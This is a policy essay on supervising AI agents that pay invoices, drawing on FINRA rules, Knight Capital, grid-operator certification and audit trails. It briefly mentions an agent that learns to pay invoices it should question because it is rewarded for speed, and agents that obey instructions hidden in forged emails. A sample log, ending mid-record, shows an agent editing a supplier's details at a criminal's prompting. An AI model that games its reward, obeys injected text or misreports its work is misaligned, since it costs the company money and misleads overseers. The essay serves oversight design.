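Rule 3110 makes particular people responsible for supervision. A brokerage must assign every registered broker to a supervisor and put a principal, a manager with a supervisory license, in charge of each type of business. Under FINRA's *3110. Supervision*, a principal can have others review some letters and emails but remains responsible for that review. A supervisor can't supervise her own work, and the people she supervises can't set her pay or decide whether she keeps her job. A firm too small to arrange this must write down why it can't and how it supervises her instead.

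The firm must also keep written supervisory procedures, which set out who reviews what, how and how often. It must update them promptly when the law or its own system changes. An examiner can then check whether the procedures are good enough and whether the firm follows them.

A principal must review all of the firm's securities transactions and leave written evidence of the review. This would be impractical for a firm with a million trades a day, so FINRA lets firms skip the detailed review of each trade if they have a good system for finding the riskiest ones. For letters and emails, the evidence must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action the firm took on a significant problem. FINRA adds, "Merely opening a communication is not sufficient review." That sentence would be just as useful in a rule about approving payments.

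Firms must inspect offices with supervisory duties at least once a year and other branches at least every three years. The inspector normally can't work at the office or report to anyone who does. Some firms have inspected offices remotely under a pilot program, which FINRA now wants to make permanent (Shaw, 2026, *FINRA moves to make remote inspections permanent for brokerages*). An inspector could probably examine an invoice agent remotely too, since most of the evidence is on a computer.

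Inspections must also test how an office sends customers' money to other people's accounts and how it changes customers' details. In both cases the firm needs a documented way to confirm the instruction with the customer, notify them or follow up. A nearly identical rule for invoice agents could require an employee to contact the supplier before the agent pays a new account.

Under Rule 3120, a principal tests whether the procedures work, changes the ones that don't, and reports the results every year, according to Global Relay's *FINRA Rule 3120*. Under Rule 3130, the chief executive certifies that the firm has processes for writing, testing and updating its procedures, and that he has discussed them with the chief compliance officer in the past 12 months. He doesn't certify that nobody broke a rule, but he will find it harder to claim later that someone else was responsible for supervision.

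### What "reasonably designed" leaves open

All three rules use the phrase "reasonably designed". Firms must have procedures reasonably designed to achieve compliance, so the test mainly concerns the design rather than the outcome. Suppose a company's clerk phones a supplier to confirm a new bank account, but the supplier's bookkeeper is part of the fraud and confirms it. The company loses its money even though its procedure was probably reasonable. A company with no procedure would fail the test even if nobody had ever defrauded it.

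FINRA lists factors that a firm must consider, such as its size, business volume, product complexity, and "red flags" that suggest misconduct. It mostly doesn't say how many reviewers a firm needs, how long they should spend on each item, or how many items they should sample.

This flexibility lets FINRA act against failures that no rule writer would have thought to list. In November 2026 it fined a brokerage $4.2 million for weak controls during rapid growth. According to A&O Shearman's *FINRA Fines Brokerage Firm $4.2 Million For Anti-Money Laundering* (2026), FINRA found the firm had approved more than 120,000 accounts without a reasonable basis for knowing who the customers were. More than 50 of those customers had submitted a photo of a scenic landscape instead of an identity document. The firm also failed to promptly investigate an account that set off nearly 13,000 alerts in about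 18 months. It neither admitted nor denied the findings.

FINRA could bring this case without a specific rule against landscape photos. But the conduct began in January 2020, and the firm didn't learn what was unreasonable until more than six years later. A retailer with one AI agent handling invoices would probably prefer to know in advance what counts as unreasonable.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

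Overseeing trading algorithms is the closest thing FINRA and the SEC have to a long record of supervising software that acts by itself. On August 1, 2012, one of these algorithms cost Knight Capital, a large American stock trading firm, more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

The SEC had adopted its market access rule in 2010 to prevent this sort of accident. A broker-dealer must have controls that check each order before it reaches an exchange and block any that exceeds preset credit or capital limits or is clearly wrong in price or size. The firm must review these controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

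The SEC's 2013 order against Knight describes what went wrong:

1. Knight's order router still contained a program called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and kept sending them until it had filled the order. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the filled shares and didn't retest Power Peg, which could no longer tell when to stop.
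2. In late July 2012 Knight installed new software on the router's eight servers. The new software reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked his work.
3. When the market opened on August 1, the signal switched on Power Peg on that server. While handling 212 small customer orders, the router sent millions of orders and made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.
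4. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem while trading continued. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, so Power Peg started running on those too.

Before the market opened, Knight's system sent employees 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

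Knight lacked several fairly simple controls. The router didn't compare the orders it sent with the orders it had received, a check that would have exposed the problem almost immediately. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Knight also had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check new software, and too little guidance on what to do in an emergency, such as when to disconnect the router.

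The chief executive's certificate was also defective. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the market access rule, but he was supposed to certify that the controls complied. The SEC found that this was an unintentional drafting error and that he hadn't noticed it when he signed.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3 percent of its loss, in the SEC's first case under the rule, and agreed to hire an independent consultant. Investors had to rescue the firm within days of the accident, and it merged with a competitor the following year. Knight already had a strong financial reason to avoid the accident, so a bigger fine might not have made much difference. A rule that specifically required a second person to check each installation might have done more to prevent it.

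The accident also shows why a limit on each action isn't enough. Suppose the manufacturer caps each payment at $5,000. A malfunctioning agent could still make 400 payments of $4,999 and send out almost $2 million. The manufacturer also needs software that enforces a limit on the total.

In March 2015 FINRA published Regulatory Notice 15-09, which suggests ways to supervise trading algorithms. It covers risk assessment, software development, testing, the operation of trading systems, and communication between compliance staff and the people who build the algorithms. It suggests, for example, that firms test new code away from the live market, track changes, and be able to switch off an algorithm quickly. The notice created no new rules, although FINRA later required the people who design such algorithms to register. Most of the suggestions would suit AI agents fairly well, but testing is harder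 because an agent that reads emails can receive a much wider range of inputs than an algorithm that reads prices.

### What FINRA has told firms about agents

FINRA's first main notice on generative AI, Regulatory Notice 24-09, came out in June 2024 and mostly reminded firms that existing rules still applied. Supervision under Rule 3110 should cover matters such as data privacy and model accuracy, whether the firm built the tool or bought it, according to InvestmentNews' *Follow the rules, ask questions when using gen AI, Finra tells firms*. FX News Group's *FINRA reminds firms of their regulatory obligations when using Gen AI* explains that which other rules apply depends on how the firm uses the tool.

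FINRA (2025) added a section on agents to its 2026 oversight report. Agents might act without approval, exceed their authority, make decisions that are hard to trace, misuse sensitive data or lack the specialist knowledge for a task. A developer might also reward an agent for the wrong thing. For example, an agent rewarded for clearing invoices quickly may learn to pay the ones it should question.

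The report suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to involve a person, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions. Its advice on generative AI in general includes testing, logging prompts and outputs, and recording which model version was used. It also describes an effective practice of giving every account, including software accounts, only the access it needs. But these are measures that firms "may wish to consider", so an examiner can't penalize a firm just for ignoring them.

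In January 2026 Ruppert described six kinds of agents that brokerages were starting to explore, including agents that write software, look for fraud, monitor trading for manipulation, and execute trades. The market access rule already requires a brokerage to put automatic limits on an agent that sends orders to an exchange, but no equivalent rule covers an agent that pays the brokerage's office bills.

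| Source | What it covers | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules 3110, 3120 and 3130 | How a brokerage supervises its people and business, whatever tools they use | Yes |
| Market access rule | Orders that a broker-dealer sends to an exchange | Yes |
| Notice 15-09 | Trading algorithms | No, it suggests practices |
| Notice 24-09 | Generative AI | It adds no duties, but the rules it refers to are binding |
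| 2026 oversight report | Agents, among many other topics | No |
| Ruppert's article | Types of agents and their risks | No |

The suggestions may still matter in practice, because an examiner can ask whether a firm that ignored them has a reasonably designed system. The law firm Snell & Wilmer argues in *FINRA's 2026 oversight report signals a supervisory reckoning for autonomous AI* that Rules 3110 and 3120 apply once an AI system can take actions. FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, has said that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. He wants firms to have people who are accountable for AI processes and look at the results. Katten's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026) reports that the SEC plans to examine whether firms' use of AI fits their supervisory duties.

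However, Rule 3110 is mainly about supervising people, and agents differ from human employees. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, at first recommended treating AI systems as "synthetic employees". InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the Board dropped the idea from its final guidance in October 2026 and stressed that agents reason differently from people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The guidance instead recommends that financial firms define the conditions under which an agent must ask for approval.

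FINRA had apparently not issued a rule or notice specifically on AI agents by early December 2026. Its existing rules provide a structure for the minimum supervision rule, but someone else will have to write the details.

### A sample rule for the invoice agent

The invented rule below would apply to the manufacturer and to any other company with a similar agent. The numbers are only illustrations.

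| Part | Sample text | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | This rule covers any AI agent that can send a payment or change where a payment goes | Rule 3110 covers each type of securities business |
| Named supervisor | The company names an employee who is responsible for the agent and has the authority to stop it. Her pay may not depend on how many invoices it processes | Rule 3110's named supervisors and limits on conflicts of interest |
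| Permission limits | The company sets a maximum for each payment and for each day's total. Software enforces both, and the agent can't change them | The market access rule's preset limits |
| Actions needing approval | An employee approves every payment to a new bank account before the money moves, after confirming the account through contact details already on file | Rule 3110's checks on transfers and changes of details |
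| Stop control | The supervisor can halt all payments within one minute and see which ones went through. The software halts them itself if the agent reaches the daily limit | Notice 15-09's advice on switching off an algorithm |
| Sample review | Every week, someone who doesn't approve payments checks a random 1 percent of the actions that needed no approval, or a different share that the company has justified in writing | Rule 3110's risk-based reviews |
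| Testing | The company tests the limits, the stop control and the reviewers before the agent starts, after any major change and every three months. The chief executive signs the yearly results | Rules 3120 and 3130 |

Software has to enforce the limits, as it does in AP2, because a forged email might persuade the agent to ignore an instruction. The contact details must already be on file because a criminal who sends a forged invoice can put his own phone number on it.

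The rule requires a company to name a supervisor but doesn't limit how many agents she can supervise. FINRA handles a similar problem by presuming that a principal who runs a supervisory office on site will run only one such office. A firm can give her more, but it must consider factors such as whether she has "the capacity and time" and record why the arrangement is reasonable. The rule for agents could use the same presumption, although one agent might do as much work as a whole office.

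### How many reviewers would this take?

Suppose a larger company has an invoice agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, including payments, changes to supplier records and messages. If 2 percent of these need approval, reviewers will receive 200 requests a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them will take 10 hours.

If a reviewer can concentrate on this work for five hours a day, the company needs two reviewers, plus someone to cover for illness and holidays. Checking 1 percent of the other 9,800 actions takes almost five more hours a day. The total of about 15 hours a day may be worthwhile if the agent replaces 20 clerks, but not if it replaces two.

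The result depends heavily on which actions need approval. If 5 percent of actions needed approval instead of 2 percent, the company would need 25 hours of review a day. A regulator that adds a few harmless-looking items to the list could make the agent too expensive to run, or give companies a strong reason to rush the reviews.

Suppose the company hires only one reviewer. She has 300 minutes a day for 200 requests, or 90 seconds each. If she takes three minutes on each, she will leave 100 unreviewed each day, and by the end of the week 500 suppliers may be waiting. Her manager will probably ask her to speed up. The rule should therefore require the agent to wait when its reviewers fall behind. An examiner could catch understaffing without reading any invoices, by multiplying the number of daily requests by the usual review time and comparing the result with the staff schedule.

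I would not fix the three minutes in the rule.

Some requests take ten seconds to review and others take half an hour, so each company should measure its own review times and show the examiner how it measured them.

### Catching reviewers who don't read

A company's reviewers could click "approve" without reading, and the company could still follow every part of the sample rule except the testing. This worry is realistic because FINRA has found that brokerages' reviews of electronic communications are often too shallow, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*.

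Timestamps reveal the worst cases of careless review. A reviewer who approves 200 payments in ten minutes has spent an average of three seconds on each. But she could also open a request, leave it unread and approve it three minutes later. A high approval rate is also weak evidence of carelessness, because a good agent will mostly send her legitimate payments.

A better test is to put false requests in the queue and count how many she rejects. Airport security systems do something similar when they add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A false request could list a bank account that differs by one digit from the one the supplier confirmed. The payment software would block the request even if she approved it, so no money would move.

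Suppose the company sends each reviewer 20 false requests over three months and expects her to reject at least 16. A reviewer who approves requests without reading them will probably miss all 20. One who catches 90 percent of false requests on average has about a 96 percent chance of passing, while one who catches half has less than a 1 percent chance. With only five false requests and a pass mark of four, the reviewer who catches half would pass almost one time in five, so a test that small does little to screen out weak reviewers.

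The company also has to count the legitimate payments that she rejects, because otherwise she could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The test only covers mistakes that its author thought of, but it would still catch some remarkable failures. The brokerage that FINRA fined might have found its problem years earlier if it had submitted a few landscape photos to its own identity checks.

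### Fixed numbers or a general standard?

A fixed number tells a company what it has to do. But companies can exploit it, for example by splitting an $18,000 invoice into four payments of $4,500 to stay below a $5,000 approval threshold. It can also be unsuitable for unusually small or large companies. If a retailer's agent takes 30 actions a week, a 1 percent sample is less than one action. If a bank's agent takes a million, the sample is 10,000, although a sample of 3,000 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one instance of a mistake that occurs once in a thousand actions.

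FINRA is considering a move from a fixed requirement to a general standard. A principal must currently approve, before use, most advertisements and other written messages that go to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) proposes to let each firm decide which categories need this approval, based on factors such as the complexity of the product and the experience of the person who prepared the message. Firms that don't review everything in advance would have to train their staff and check that the staff follow the procedures. One reason for the proposal is the speed and volume at which AI can produce messages.

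*FINRA Pressed To Tighten 'Finfluencer,' AI Communications* (Corso, 2026) reports that state regulators have urged FINRA to monitor brokerages' use of AI in such messages more closely. *Sarthak Gupta Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, which responds to the proposal, argues that the choice between advance approval and risk-based supervision is the wrong debate, and that firms should have to demonstrate control over the system. Gupta has a point, but firms still need to know what would demonstrate control.

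The case for flexibility is also weaker for payments than for advertisements. FINRA proposes to let firms file certain fund advertisements after they start using them instead of before. It considers the risk relatively small, partly because only about 13 percent of those filings from 2023 to 2025 broke its rules. A firm can withdraw a misleading advertisement, although some customers may already have acted on it. A company that sent 13 percent of its payments to the wrong account might never recover the money.

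The minimum supervision rule should therefore use fixed requirements for a few actions that are hard to reverse, such as paying a new bank account. For other actions, it could set a default number to check and let companies depart from it if they write down a good reason. FINRA already does this for small locations that don't count as branches. It presumes that a firm will inspect them at least every three years unless the firm documents why a longer gap is appropriate. Under the sample rule, the bank could check 3,000 actions instead of 10,000 if it showed the examiner its calculation, and the retailer could check all 30.

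## Qualifying the people who supervise

The sample rule lets a company choose its agent's supervisor and test its own reviewers, so nobody outside the company checks whether either is competent. But at brokerages and grid operators, many key staff must first pass an outside body's exam.

### Exams for brokers and algorithm designers

A principal at a general brokerage usually has to pass the Series 24 exam. It has 150 scored questions, lasts three hours and 45 minutes, and requires a score of 70 percent to pass, according to FINRA's *Series 24*. Candidates need a member firm to sponsor them. They must also pass an introductory exam and usually an exam in the kind of work they will supervise. For example, a candidate who passes the Series 24 and the Series 57, the trader's exam, can supervise traders.

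The second exam matters because a candidate can earn a passing total score despite a serious gap in knowledge. FINRA devotes 32 of the 150 questions to the supervision of trading. A candidate needs 105 correct answers, so she could get all 32 wrong and still pass by answering 105 of the other 118 correctly.

Since January 2017, some people who design trading algorithms have had to pass the Series 57 too. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 16-21* applies to anyone primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithm that generates or routes orders for stocks and certain other securities. It also applies to whoever supervises that work day to day. FINRA wanted each firm to have at least one person who understood both the trading strategy and the code. A lead developer therefore has to register, but a junior developer on her team usually doesn't.

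If a firm buys a finished algorithm and doesn't significantly modify it, no developer at the firm has to register, but the person who monitors the algorithm does. The same approach would suit a manufacturer that buys an AI agent to process invoices, since it can send its own supervisor to an exam but not the seller's engineers.

FINRA counts a change to an algorithm's code as significant if it affects how the strategy works. Replacing a strategy's benchmark stock index generally counts, while changing the data supplier generally doesn't. For an AI agent, an SRO should also count a new underlying model as significant, even if the manufacturer's own code stays the same, because the agent may start making different mistakes.

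The requirement still has gaps. The technician who missed one of Knight Capital's eight servers probably wouldn't have had to register, because FINRA exempts people who only connect an algorithm to the firm's computer systems. The Series 57 exam also mainly covers trading rules, so passing it doesn't show that a developer can find a bug.

Registered algorithm developers must take the same continuing education as traders (Schulte Roth & Zabel, 2016). FINRA now requires some of this training every year, and people who miss the deadline can't do work that needs registration until they finish it. For serious misconduct, FINRA can bar someone from working at any member firm. This is a severe penalty for a career broker, but a similar bar would mean much less to a clerk who supervises an invoice agent, unless every company that used such agents had to check a register before hiring her.

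### Certification and authority on the grid

NERC has four exams for the operators who run the grid from control rooms. One is for reliability coordinators, who oversee a wide region. The others cover transmission, balancing supply and demand, and a combination of the two. According to NERC, certified operators write and update the exams with help from testing specialists, and certificate holders renew their certification every three years through continuing education.

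The program has traditionally required 200 hours of training per renewal for reliability coordinators and 140 or 160 for the others. At least 30 of those hours had to involve simulations. NERC also requires companies that control the most critical parts of the grid to train their operators for emergencies on a simulator or something similar. An operator may go years without needing to cut off power to a city, so she can't rely on learning how to do it on the job. The clerk may likewise go years without needing to stop the invoice agent in a hurry.

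Training is not much use if an operator needs a manager's approval before she can act. NERC's older standard PER-001 required companies to give their operators the authority to act in real time, and to document that operators could cut off customers in an emergency without approval from a superior. NERC later listed the standard for retirement. The newer *Transmission Operations* standard requires each transmission operator to "act to maintain the reliability" of its area, but it uses "transmission operator" to mean a company rather than an individual.

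The older wording is a better model for AI agents. If the rule only required the manufacturer to stop a malfunctioning agent, the clerk might wait for her manager to come back from lunch. She should hold written authority to stop it herself.

### Do exams change how people behave?

The best evidence comes from a different exam, the Series 66 for investment advisers. According to MIT Sloan, FINRA administers the exam, but the North American Securities Administrators Association, which represents state and provincial regulators, designs it. Until the end of 2009, 80 percent of the exam covered rules and ethics and 20 percent covered technical material, such as how particular investments work. In 2010 the split became 50–50.

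*Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) used this change to compare advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had passed different versions of the exam. The data covered nearly 1.2 million advisers and other financial representatives from 2007 to 2017 (Insurance Journal, *Teaching Ethics*, 2019). The study measured misconduct with BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database of disciplinary records and customer disputes. Advisers who had passed the version with more on rules and ethics were about 25 percent less likely to commit misconduct.

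The difference also appeared in cases of fraud and theft, which advisers surely knew were wrong whichever exam they had taken. The researchers therefore think the exam changed what advisers considered acceptable, as well as which rules they knew. Advisers who passed the older exam were also 6.5 percent more likely to leave firms that were heading for a major scandal, according to Walsh's *Can ethics be taught?*. If a company's licensed supervisors keep resigning, an SRO might therefore ask why.

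This is fairly good evidence that an exam's content matters, but it doesn't show how much an exam helps compared with no exam. It also concerns misconduct, whereas a clerk who approves payments without reading them may be honest but tired. The effect was largest for inexperienced advisers and often disappeared for advisers with a history of misconduct or at firms where misconduct was common. If the manufacturer's managers reward the clerk for clearing her queue quickly, an exam probably won't do much to make her careful.

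Licensing is also expensive. A 2015 White House report found that more than a quarter of American workers needed a license, and that licensing raised prices by 3 to 16 percent in the studies it reviewed. Most of the research did not find that stricter licensing improved quality. The economists Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas later studied occupations that some states license more than others, and estimated that licensing reduced the total benefit workers and customers got from an occupation by about 12 percent.

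These costs depend partly on how long it takes to qualify. Suppose 60,000 companies each need two supervisors for their agents. If preparing for and taking a test takes eight hours, the 120,000 supervisors will spend 960,000 hours on it, or about 480 years of full-time work. If they instead need a license that takes 200 hours to earn, they will spend about 12,000 years. A short test for a specific job therefore makes more sense for the clerk than a general license to supervise AI.

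### A practical test for supervisors

A multiple-choice exam could test whether the clerk knows the rules, but not whether she would notice a forged invoice. The hypothetical test below uses a simulated agent and takes about four hours. Its pass marks are only illustrative.

| What she must show | What she does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the task | Answers 20 questions on purchasing, such as which documents must match before a payment | 16 correct |
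| Ability to read agent logs | Reads six records of the agent's steps and finds where each went wrong, such as where the agent obeyed an instruction hidden in an email | 5 of 6 |
| Recognition of planted errors | Reviews 60 payment requests, 12 of which contain errors | Rejects at least 10 of the 12, and no more than 5 of the 48 good ones |
| Use of the stop control | Notices, without warning, that the agent is paying one invoice repeatedly, and stops it | Stops it within two minutes and lists the payments that went through |

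She has to pass every part, so a perfect score on purchasing can't make up for failing to stop the agent.

The pass mark of 10 out of 12 planted errors would stop nearly everyone who catches only half of them. Someone who catches 70 percent has about a 25 percent chance of passing on one attempt, but a 58 percent chance of passing at least once in three. Frequent retakes would therefore let many mediocre supervisors through. FINRA makes candidates wait 30 days after a first or second failure and 180 days after a third, which gives them time to improve and slows repeated guessing.

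Companies could cheat in other ways. If the SRO reuses the same planted errors, a training firm will soon sell a list of them. The SRO should write the test itself, because a company could choose errors that its staff are certain to catch. A company might send its best employee to the test and then let others work under her login. FINRA's *Series 27 Content Outline* warns of severe penalties for cheating on its exams, and an SRO would need similar penalties for employers who help their staff cheat.

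Candidates might use another AI system to find the errors. This isn't necessarily cheating, since the company may let the clerk use the same system at work. But the test should then include errors that the system misses, or it will mostly measure the system's ability instead of the candidate's.

Even an honest score will probably overstate the share of errors the clerk catches at work. One in five requests in the test contains an error, but at work it might be one in a thousand, and people are worse at noticing rare things. In a 2005 laboratory experiment modeled on baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. False requests added to her normal queue test her under more realistic conditions, so the company should keep adding them after she passes.

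### Licensed safety officers

Thomas proposes licensing a different group, the safety officers at AI developers. The SRO could require a license for any officer who signs off on a model's mandatory safety evaluations. Safety officers from all the developers would also form a committee that could warn the SRO's board directly about new risks, as a committee of technical experts does at NERC.

The license would make each officer personally accountable for what she signed. It would also be portable, so an officer who refused to approve a dangerous model could more easily find another job. But unlike an outside auditor, she would still work for the company whose models she was judging.

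Suppose a developer gives its safety officer two days to check 40 evaluations before a launch. If she signs off and the model later helps someone break into a hospital's computers, the developer can point out that a licensed professional approved it. She could lose her career over a decision she had no real chance to get right. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because she absorbs the blame for a system she barely controlled. The same could happen to the clerk if her employer gave her a certificate and too many payments to review.

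FINRA has faced a version of this problem with brokerages' chief compliance officers. It explained in 2022 that it would charge an officer with failing to supervise only if her firm had made her responsible for supervising. Even then, FINRA would count it in her favor if the firm had given her too little staff, money or training, or too many other duties.

An SRO for AI should probably go further and penalize the company first when it hasn't given a license holder enough time or authority. It could require each sign-off to state how long the officer had and what she couldn't check. If she refused to sign and the company found someone else who would, the SRO could require the company to send it her objections before release. Otherwise, a company could keep replacing its safety officers until it found one who agreed with it.

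### How quickly would the test go out of date?

Some parts of an exam for agent supervisors would last for years. In 2014, FINRA's Regulatory Notice 14-33 set out the five functions that the Series 24 exam covers, and the exam still has the same five. A question about matching an invoice to a purchase order should last about as long, because criminals were forging invoices long before AI agents existed.

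The logs and planted errors might stay useful for only six to twelve months, since developers often release several models a year and each can fail in new ways. An SRO that had to change its rules whenever it changed the test would quickly fall behind. In September 2014, FINRA's board announced a group of initiatives that included registration for algorithm designers, and that requirement took effect 28 months later. The rule for agents should therefore specify the four skills and let the SRO's staff replace the questions and planted errors without a new rule.

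The Series 24 exam tries out new questions by including 10 that don't count toward the score. An SRO could try out a few new planted errors in the same way and keep those that good supervisors catch more often than bad supervisors do. NERC's three-year renewal would be too slow for this work. A yearly retest would be safer, with a short extra test whenever the company replaced the agent's underlying model.

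Agents may eventually make errors so subtle that even good supervisors can't catch 10 out of 12. The SRO would then be under pressure to lower the pass mark so that companies could fill the job. FINRA sets pass marks that don't depend on how well other candidates do, and an SRO for AI should do the same. If almost nobody can pass, the company should restrict what the agent can do, for example by blocking payments to new accounts altogether.

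## Keeping records that an examiner can check

On a busy Friday, a clerk who has passed every part of the supervisor's test can still approve payments without reading them. An examiner who visits six months later won't have seen her do it. If he asks the manufacturer how it supervised its invoice agent, somebody will write an account that may contain no lies but makes the company look as good as possible.

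An audit trail is a time-ordered record that lets an outsider reconstruct who or what acted, and on whose authority. It is better evidence than the manufacturer's own account of events because software records each payment as it happens, before anyone knows which payments will matter. The evidence is stronger if another organization holds a matching record. The manufacturer could delete an embarrassing payment from its own files, but the payment would still appear on the bank's statement.

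### From OATS to the Consolidated Audit Trail

In 1996 the SEC found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market had coordinated their price quotes, and that FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), had failed to police them. As part of the settlement, the NASD agreed to build an audit trail. Its Order Audit Trail System (OATS) started collecting order reports from brokers in 1999, so the NASD no longer had to wait for a complaint and then ask a firm for its order tickets.

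OATS covered only the NASD's members, and at first only Nasdaq stocks. The exchanges kept separate records. The separate records became a serious problem after the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell nearly 1,000 points, much of it within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. Government staff had to combine data from many sources to explain the crash, and took almost five months to publish their findings.

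In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build a single system, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Brokers didn't start reporting to it until June 2020, ten years after the 2010 flash crash, and FINRA retired its own Order Audit Trail System (OATS) the following year.

### Following one order

Suppose a customer asks her broker, firm A, to buy 1,000 shares. A passes the order to firm B, which sends it to an exchange. The CAT would receive records like these, which are invented and simplified:

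| Time | Who reports | Event | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:15:02.114 | A | Receives the customer's order | Account C-40, order A-17 |
| 10:15:02.131 | A | Sends the order to B | Order A-17, route R-88 |
| 10:15:02.140 | B | Receives the order from A | Route R-88, order B-52 |
| 10:15:02.900 | B | Buys 1,000 of the same shares for itself | Order B-53 |
| 10:15:04.155 | B | Sends the customer's order to the exchange | Order B-52, route R-91 |
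| 10:15:04.156 | Exchange | Receives the order from B | Route R-91, order X-6 |
| 10:15:04.160 | Exchange | Fills the order at a slightly higher price | Order X-6, trade T-9 |

The system links A's records to B's because both contain R-88, and B's to the exchange's because both contain R-91. If B leaves out R-88, the system can't link A's records to B's, and B has to correct its report.

An investigator who suspects B of trading ahead of its customers could search for every case in which B bought a stock for itself while holding a customer's order to buy the same stock. The search would find this order, which B held for two seconds. B couldn't plausibly claim that it received the order at 10:15:04, because A reported sending it two seconds earlier. The investigator would then know what to ask, though B might still have a defense, such as that the traders who bought the shares couldn't see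 customers' orders.

Brokers' clocks can differ from official time by up to 50 milliseconds, so the recorded nine-millisecond gap between A sending the order and B receiving it means very little.

The CAT is also too slow to stop an accident in progress, such as Knight Capital's, which lasted 45 minutes. Firms report by 8 a.m. on the next trading day, and the system finishes linking the records by 8 a.m. on the fifth day after the trade. Katten's *Declawing The CAT* (2025) explains that the system used to produce provisional links on the first evening but now does so only if a regulator asks.

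### Cost, privacy and control

When the SEC approved the CAT plan in 2016, it expected the system to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. Mondaq's *The CAT's Ninth Life* reports that the annual cost had risen to over $248 million by 2025, mainly because trading and message volumes had grown. InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, complained that costs had "ballooned beyond belief". Cuts brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million, still nearly three times the original estimate.

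Some of the savings came from storing data for less time. The CAT originally had to keep data for six years. The SEC reduced this to five in 2025, and in March 2026 it let the system delete everything older than three years (SEC, 2026). If an investigation is slow, the linked records may now be deleted before investigators can use them.

The industry has also fought over who should pay for the CAT. A 2023 SEC order let the exchanges and FINRA pass all of their CAT costs to their members while keeping control of the system. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the order in July 2025, partly because it allowed this and partly because the SEC had relied on an outdated economic analysis, according to National Law Review's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model* (2025). The ruling left the CAT running, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC's 2023 Funding Order for the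 Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025).

The SEC then adopted a two-year funding model that splits the cost of each trade evenly among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange or SRO, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners* (Berry and Coleman, May 2026) backed a new challenge in the same court by the American Securities Association, a trade group, and Citadel Securities, a trading firm.

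Other critics object to the CAT on privacy grounds. Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Victory for liberty* calls it one of the financial sector's most intrusive surveillance programs. The institute isn't neutral, since it filed a brief against the funding order, but a database of everyone's trades would clearly attract hackers and be easy for officials to misuse. A class action in Texas challenged the CAT's constitutionality, and the judge paused the case in July 2025 while the SEC reviewed the system, according to Katten's *Texas Court Stays CAT Class Action, But Reporting Must Continue*. The SEC has since permanently stopped the CAT from collecting information that identifies customers. An investigator can still follow account C-40 through the records, but has to ask the broker to identify its owner.

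On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the CAT. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* explains that 29 SROs jointly own the system, which the SEC believes has made it hard to administer. Brokers would report much the same information as they do now. Congress would fund the system, but the SEC recovers its budget through fees on the SROs, which will probably pass the cost on to brokers and customers. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register, according to the SEC (2026).

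An SRO for AI agents could avoid some of this trouble by deciding who pays before it builds anything. It would also have less need for a central database. A stock order can pass through several firms in a fraction of a second, but most of an invoice agent's work happens inside one company. That company could keep its own logs in a standard format and hand over the relevant part when an examiner asks.

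### What an agent's log should contain

A stock order goes through a short list of standard events. An agent's work varies more, so its log needs more context:

| Entry | What an examiner can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Agent and model version | Whether the company tested the system it was actually using |
| Person responsible | Who had the authority to stop the agent |
| Instructions | What the company asked for, and whether an email contained a hidden instruction |
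| Permissions | What the agent could have done, including things it hadn't yet tried |
| Each tool call and its result | What the agent did, and whether it worked |
| Approvals, with the time taken | Who approved an action, what she saw on her screen, and how long she looked at it |
| Stops | Who or what halted the agent, and which actions had already gone through |

The record should include what the reviewer saw, which is easy to forget. If the screen showed a clerk approving a payment only the supplier's name and the amount, she could not have noticed a new bank account, and the examiner should blame whoever designed the screen.

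Ordinary software outside the agent should write these entries, because an agent's own summary of its work may leave out a step or describe one that never happened.

### Finding a failure in a sample log

Suppose the manufacturer's invoice agent pays $4,800 to a criminal posing as a supplier called Hill Tools. The log begins with the settings in force that morning. The agent was version 3.2, it ran on a model that the company had tested in October, and its supervisor was Dana Ortiz. It could pay up to $5,000 at a time and could edit suppliers' contact details. Its instruction was to pay invoices that matched a purchase order. The log continues:

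| Time | Who or what acted | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02:10 | Agent | Reads an email from "Hill Tools" with an invoice, a new bank account and a new phone number | Email saved |
| 09:02:14 | Agent | Compares the invoice with the purchase order | They match |
| 09:02:19 | Agent | Replaces Hill Tools' phone number in the supplier file | Change accepted |
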